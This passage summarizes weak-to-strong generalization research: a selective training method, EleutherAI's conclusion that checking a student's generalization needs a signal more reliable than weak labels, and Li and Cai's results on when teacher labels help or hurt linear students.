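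*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When it predicts that it knows, it trains on its own answer, and otherwise it trains on the teacher's. The method discards no questions, but the student has to learn to make this prediction from questions with known answers.

EleutherAI's researchers concluded that someone has to use a more reliable signal than the weak labels to check whether a student has generalized as intended. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for linear students and squared error. Such a student copies only the teacher errors it can represent. In one example, the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

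A researcher can't tell from unlabeled data alone whether training on a teacher's labels will help or hurt. Li and Cai describe two possible worlds with the same inputs, teacher outputs and student outputs, but different true answers. In one, the student's error is higher than the teacher's (4.25 versus 3.25), and in the other it is lower (8.25 versus 11.25). A confidence measure computed from those outputs would be identical in both worlds. A few true labels can resolve the question. When choosing among several teachers, the number of labels a researcher needs depends on how many teachers there are and how much their students differ, but not on how many features the student uses.
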